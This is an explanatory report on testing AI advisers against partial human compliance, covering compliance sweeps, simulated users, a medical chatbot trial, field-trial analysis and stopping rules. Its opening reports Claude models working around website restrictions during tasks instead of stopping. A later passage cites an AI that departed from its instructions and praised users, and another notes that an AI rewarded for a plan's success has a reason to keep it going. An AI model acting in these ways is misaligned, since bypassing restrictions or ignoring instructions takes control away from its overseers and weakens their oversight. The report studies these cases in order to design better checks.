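Some developers are now writing rules for what an AI should do when it meets a refusal or a restriction. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft released in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft hasn't yet used it in training, so there is no evidence of how well models follow it.

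This kind of ranking avoids the weakness of the off-switch game because the model doesn't have to be uncertain about its goal to stop. The rule is less clear about what an adviser must do when the person refusing isn't in charge of it. If a city tells its AI to get as many residents as possible to isolate, a resident's refusal hinders the task but doesn't challenge the city's control of the AI. The city would have to state separately that the AI must respect residents' refusals.

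Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows why developers need to check behaviour as well as write rules. The company found cases in which its Claude models worked around restrictions during tasks instead of stopping. Some involved real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. These cases don't show how often this happens, and none involved pressure on someone who had refused advice. But a model that treats a website's restriction as an obstacle to its task might treat a resident's refusal the same way.

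Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). A city could similarly have separate software control an outbreak adviser's outgoing messages. After a resident refuses, the software could allow one request for a reason and one correction, then block further messages on the subject unless she asks for them or the facts change.

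## Testing a plan against partial compliance

Every method described so far depends on an estimate of how people will respond, and some estimates will be wrong. A city should therefore test a plan before residents rely on it and keep checking it afterwards.

Suppose a city that closed ten schools during an outbreak now wants to reopen them and ask families to test their children every week, keeping home any child who tests positive. Each case infects 0.9 others a week later while the schools are closed, and 2 × (1 − 0.8p) others once they reopen, where p is the share of infected children who take the test. These numbers are invented to illustrate what a test of the plan should look for.

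### What to measure

The main result of testing a plan is the response curve. In this example, the number of people each case infects falls in a straight line from 2, if nobody tests, to 0.4, if everyone does.

Comparing the worst point on the curve with baseline behaviour shows how much the city is risking. Here the worst point is 2, at zero compliance, and the baseline is 0.9. The risk is higher than baseline because the city opens the schools whether or not families test.

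The city also needs a start level, the compliance below which it should not begin. Setting 2 × (1 − 0.8p) equal to 0.9 gives p = 0.6875, so the schools should stay closed unless about 69% of infected children will take the test. If a curve crosses the baseline several times, the highest crossing is the safe start level.

Finally, the test should compare each school or group with its own baseline. An average can improve while some people end up worse off, as the rubella modelling showed for Nigerian states.

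### Simulation sweeps

A simulation sweep runs the plan at many compliance levels, such as every ten percentage points from 0% to 100%. It then holds the level fixed and varies who complies and when. Each combination needs many runs because outbreaks also depend on chance. If a hospital never overflows in 100 runs, the true probability of an overflow could still be about 3%, and it takes about 300 runs without an overflow to support an upper limit of 1%.

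Many simulations assume each person complies at random, which can make a plan look safer than it is. In the table, every school starts with two cases, and families do 80% of the tests in every row except the first.

| What families do | New cases in five weeks | Where the outbreak grows |
|---|---|---|
| Schools stay closed | 74 | Nowhere |
| Each child tests with an 80% chance every week | 41 | Nowhere |
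| Eight schools always test and two never do | 259 | The two schools |
| Families skip half of the tests for infected children | 179 | All ten schools |
| Everyone tests for four weeks, then stops | 14 | All ten schools, from week five |

With random compliance, the plan cuts cases by about 44%, and 80% compliance is well above the start level. When noncompliance is clustered, the plan produces more than three times as many cases as keeping the schools closed. The average number of people each case infects across the ten schools is 0.72 in both rows, but cases double every week in the two schools that don't test, and the other eight can't offset that growth.

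The fourth row shows strategic non-compliance. A parent who would lose pay by staying at home has a reason to skip the test when her child seems ill. Few children are ill in any week, so this hardly changes the overall testing rate, but each case now infects 1.2 others.

Stopping early looks harmless here only because the simulation ends after five weeks. Cases double every week from then on, so a sweep should continue well past the point where people are likely to give up. It should also use a different model from the one that produced the plan, because a plan can exploit errors in that model. The rubella study used two models for a similar purpose.

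### Simulated users

A sweep represents advice as a number. When an AI system gives advice in conversation, developers can also have a second language model play the person receiving it.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this kind based on support for mobile phone customers, where the user must carry out steps that the AI can't. For example, a simulated customer has no mobile data because her phone is in airplane mode and roaming is off. The AI can enable roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. Software then checks whether the simulated phone works. The researchers combined small faults like these into 2,285 tasks and chose 114 for the benchmark. Some of the simulated customers know little about technology.

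*τ²-Bench* also ran the tasks with the AI controlling the phone itself. The 2025 models scored about 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a user instead. The best models have since almost closed that gap, with the top three scores on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* at 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%.

These scores show that an AI can guide a willing person. The simulated customer's job is to follow instructions, so a score of 99% is weak evidence of how well the AI would guide people who refuse or lose interest. Sierra, the company behind the series, followed it with τ³-Bench, which adds voice conversations and large document collections. Those are separate problems from noncompliance.

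The benchmark in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song et al., 2025) simulates users who ask for unavailable services, go off topic, lose their temper or send half-finished messages. Going off topic lowered success the most, by 29% on average across five models that are now old. But these users still give the AI all the information it needs, so the benchmark tests how it handles awkward conversations, not refusal.

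In the same work, a small model trained only on cooperative users succeeded 92% of the time with such users and 61% of the time with users who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult users to the training data raised the success rate for unavailable-service requests to 86% without lowering the rate for cooperative users.

*XYEval* (2026) uses simulated customers who keep insisting on a bad suggestion until the AI explains why the suggestion won't help. Insistence lowered scores further in most domains, and angry customers could get the AI to transfer them to a human unnecessarily. This matters for an outbreak adviser because it has to tell whether a refusal contains information or only pressure.

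*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) may come closest to testing partial compliance. Its simulated users make scheduled mistakes, such as forgetting a step. To check the schedule, its developers examined 55 episodes in which people did tasks unaided. They found 112 errors of the scheduled types and 51 others, more than half of which involved trouble with the controls, so the schedule covers about two-thirds of the errors. The schedule doesn't try to match how often people make each mistake, so the results can't predict a failure rate.

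### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI. The AI succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were too helpful. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users, and a prompt based on these findings made one simulator less realistic overall.

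A city can't correct for this by subtracting 14 points from every score, because the error varies. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated the AI's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. It was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a plan that passes may fail for those groups in particular. Changing the model that played the user shifted success rates by up to nine points.

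Safety results can change even more between simulators. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), an AI changed records before verifying the customer 32.0% of the time with one simulator and 10.4% with another. Written instructions seemed to make the AI much safer with the first simulator, but that benefit disappeared with the second.

Simulated users also fail to comply by accident. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports that an ordinary simulator failed to carry out its assigned workflow in 137 of 500 conversations, often because it skipped steps or did them out of order. A better method cut this to 34. A tester who wants 20% non-compliance should count how often the simulated users actually failed to comply, because instructions alone don't guarantee that rate.

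Simulated users may also respond too weakly to how an AI behaves, according to *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which compared 2,000 simulated conversations with studies of real users whose goals conflicted with the AI's. This is a serious problem for testing refusal, since people often refuse because of how someone has treated them. Simulated users can help find faults cheaply, but a city can't use them to estimate θ.

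### The Oxford trial

A randomised trial of medical chatbots shows how much can go wrong between good advice and a good decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Each participant had to say what level of care the patient needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

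The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
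| Participant names one in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

Participants with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

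The drop of 18 to 32 points from the first row to the second is a failure of communication that happened before anyone had advice to follow. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. The models also misinterpreted what people told them. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, though only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told her to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room, so better compliance would have made things worse for the second patient.

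The next drop, of at least 31 points, came when participants left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had named. That looks more like non-compliance than the previous drop, but participants were barely better than chance at picking the right conditions from the suggestions. The chatbots named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were right, compared with 39% of the conditions participants listed. Participants who couldn't tell which suggestion to follow weren't refusing to comply, so the trial gives strong evidence of poor communication and much weaker evidence about compliance.

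A future trial could distinguish failed communication from noncompliance by asking participants, before they decide, what the AI advised. If a participant can't say, the communication failed, but if they can and then do something else, they didn't comply. The city could fix failed communication with clearer advice, while noncompliance calls for the remedies in earlier sections.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time, much better than people did. Their results poorly predicted which scenarios people found hard.

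The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were reading about someone else's symptoms, and a person with a real headache might pay more attention or panic. Still, a city that had tested these models without users would have expected a large benefit that the trial did not find.

### Field trials

In a field trial, people use the adviser in their own lives. Some will ignore it, and some in the comparison group will get the advice from elsewhere. Suppose a city offers an outbreak adviser to a random half of its residents. Of the residents offered it, 55% follow the isolation plan and 16% catch the infection. Of the rest, 15% follow the plan because friends told them about it, and 20% catch the infection.

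Analysis by assignment compares everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, whatever they went on to do. The difference is 4 percentage points. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. It estimates the average effect of offering the adviser, counting those who ignore it. Bean and colleagues used this method because a few participants in each group used the wrong source.

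The city may also want to know how much the plan helps those who follow it because of the offer. The complier effect is

(difference in outcome) / (difference in uptake) = 4 / 0.40 = 10 percentage points

The offer raised uptake by 40 percentage points and lowered the overall average risk by 4. If it changed the outcome only for the 40% of residents whose uptake it changed, their risk must have fallen by 10 points on average.

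It would be a mistake to compare followers with non-followers instead. Suppose the residents fall into three types.

| Residents | Share | Infected without the offer | Infected with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan either way | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| Follow it only if offered the adviser | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Never follow it | 45% | 24% | 24% |

Among residents who received the offer, 9.5% of followers and 24% of non-followers catch the infection. This 14.5-point gap overstates the benefit by almost half, because people who never follow the plan were already at higher risk. Many of them may have jobs they can't leave.

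Estimating the complier effect requires several assumptions. The offer must affect infections only by getting people to follow the plan. If it also makes everyone wash their hands more, and the extra handwashing lowers infections by 1 point, the estimate is still 10 points but the true complier effect is 7.5. The offer must also not stop anyone from following the plan who would have followed it otherwise, as it might with residents who distrust the city. Finally, one resident's choice must not affect another's risk.

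Even when these assumptions hold, the estimate covers only the people this particular offer persuaded. The city can't use it to predict what would happen if sick pay brought in the 45% who never follow the plan. Testing several strengths of encouragement, such as no reminder, one reminder and daily reminders, would give more points on the response curve. This again requires that the reminders affect outcomes only by changing what people do.

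A trial should also record what the AI says. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a randomised trial in which the AI departed from its instructions. Its developers had told it to challenge people gently and not to praise their answers. It gave praise in about a third of its turns and challenged people gently in only 1.2%. Without these records, the developers would have been estimating the effect of a plan that the AI did not fully follow.

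### When one person's compliance affects others

In an outbreak or a traffic jam, what everyone else does affects people in the comparison group, so an ordinary trial can mislead badly, as it would with the shortcut app described earlier. Without the app, every driver takes 90 minutes.

| Share of drivers with the app | App users | Other drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
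| 20% | 72 minutes | 96 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 80% | 108 minutes | 114 minutes | 109 minutes |

A trial that gives the app to 80% of drivers in one city and compares them with the other drivers will measure a six-minute saving for users, even though they take 18 minutes longer than they did before the app existed.

Two-stage randomisation can detect whether drivers' use of an app affects other drivers. Researchers first randomly assign each city a share of drivers to be offered the app, such as 0%, 20% or 80%, and then choose at random which drivers in each city receive it. Comparing drivers within a city shows how having the app affects an individual driver. Comparing drivers without the app across cities shows how other people's use affects them. The city averages show how outcomes change with the share of drivers offered the app.

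Comparing across cities requires many cities, because six provide only six observations, however many drivers live in them. The cities also have to be far enough apart that they don't share traffic. Infections cross district boundaries easily, so this kind of separation may be impossible in a trial that studies them. If so, the trial will understate the effect on other people.

### Estimating compliance from logs

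Once people use an adviser, its logs can improve the estimate of the compliance function P(a | r, x). Each record needs to include the situation x, the recommendation r, whether the person saw it, and the action a they then took. The planner can estimate the function by counting how often people took action a after seeing r in situation x.

Measuring one compliance rate to within five percentage points can take 385 records. Measuring a separate rate for each combination of ten situations and five recommendations can therefore take more than 19,000 records, and even more if some situations are rare.

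Counting also gives the wrong answer if the AI chose its recommendations using something the log leaves out. Suppose it recommends the clinic mainly to people who have already said they want to go. They will go, and clinic advice will look very persuasive in the log. The AI can avoid this by choosing at random between recommendations that seem about equally good and recording the probability of each. It also needs some cases in which it gives no advice, or it can't learn what people do without it.

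The models described earlier predict outcomes from the compliance function by assuming that advice affects outcomes only through what people do. Under this assumption, two people in the same situation who do the same thing have the same expected outcome, whatever the AI told them. The planner therefore needs much less data, because it can learn the consequences of staying at home from everyone who stayed at home.

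The frightening stay-at-home notice in the first section shows one way this assumption can fail. A resident who ignores such a notice may also hide her symptoms so that nobody finds out. The assumption can also fail if the log is too coarse. "Stayed at home" could mean alone in a bedroom or at dinner with six relatives, and the advice may affect which of these the resident does.

The assumption is hard to test because advice also changes who stays at home. Suppose that out of every 100 residents, 20 would stay at home without advice and another 40 would if the city advised it. The first group is more cautious and has a 5% infection rate, while the second has a 10% rate when staying at home. Among people who stay at home, the infection rate is then 5% without advice and 8.3% with it. The rate is higher only because the advice brought less cautious people into the group, but it can look as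 though the advice itself made people ill.

The safer method is to choose recommendations at random and compare the average outcome after each one, regardless of what people did in response. This method makes no assumption about how advice works, but it requires separate data on every recommendation. A planner could use the compliance function to choose a few promising recommendations and then test those with this method.

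### Monitoring and stopping

People's responses change after release, so the city should keep measuring compliance for each recommendation and each group. It should also count how many people use the system, since compliance can rise while reporting collapses, as in the contact-tracing simulations. The city can check whether the baseline has changed by giving a small group the advice later than everyone else.

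The city should write its stopping rules before release, when it has no results to defend. In the school example, it might check a random sample of 200 children every week and pause the plan if fewer than 74% took their test. If true compliance is 80%, the plan will be paused needlessly in about 2% of weeks. If compliance has fallen to the start level of 69%, the plan will be paused in the first week about 94% of the time.

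Over 20 weeks, though, a 2% weekly risk of a needless pause becomes roughly a one in three chance of at least one. A lower trigger would reduce that risk but detect real problems later. If a pause cancels one week of lessons and a missed problem closes the schools for a term, the city should accept the false alarms.

This rule would also miss the families who skip tests when their children are ill, since overall testing stays at 80%. The city needs a second trigger based on harm, such as rising cases in any one school. Nurses could test a few children at random to find infections that families didn't report. The city still needs the first trigger because cases rise only after behaviour changes.

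Stopping a plan can also do harm. Although a city can close a reopened school in a day, it can't restore ten closed clinics once their staff have found other jobs, and ending rubella vaccination campaigns can bring back the rise in birth defects. The plan should include steps for people to take after a stop, and the city should rehearse them. Someone other than the AI should control both the measurements and the decision to stop, because an AI rewarded for the plan's success has a reason to keep it going.

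### A test procedure

The steps below start with the cheapest. A plan that fails one of them should go back for redesign before it reaches the next.

| Step | Go on only if | Tried on AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the baseline, the harm limit, the start level and the groups to protect | Everyone responsible agrees on them | Proposal |
| 2. Vary the compliance level in simulation | Expected compliance is well above the start level | Yes, on planning algorithms |
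| 3. Vary the pattern: random, clustered, strategic, stopping midway | The harm limit holds under every plausible pattern | Partly; researchers have studied some worst cases, but the full set is a proposal |
| 4. Use simulated users who make mistakes, argue and refuse | The AI neither gives in to bad suggestions nor pressures people | Yes for mistakes and arguments; refusal of a plan is a proposal |
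| 5. Run a controlled trial with people, recording what the AI said, what they understood and what they did | People with the AI do better than people without it | Yes, as in the Oxford trial; checking understanding separately is a proposal |
| 6. Run a field trial and analyse it by assignment | The group that received the offer does better | Yes, as with Alibaba's packing algorithm |
| 7. Randomise in two stages if people affect one another | People without the adviser are not harmed | Proposal for AI advice; vaccine and policy researchers use the method |
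| 8. Release in stages, with logs and written stopping rules | No stopping rule has been triggered | Staged release is common for software; stopping rules based on compliance are a proposal |

A city in the first weeks of an outbreak won't have time for all eight. It can do the first three in a few days if it already has a model of the disease. If it has to release the plan district by district, it should choose the order at random so that the districts still waiting can serve as a comparison group.
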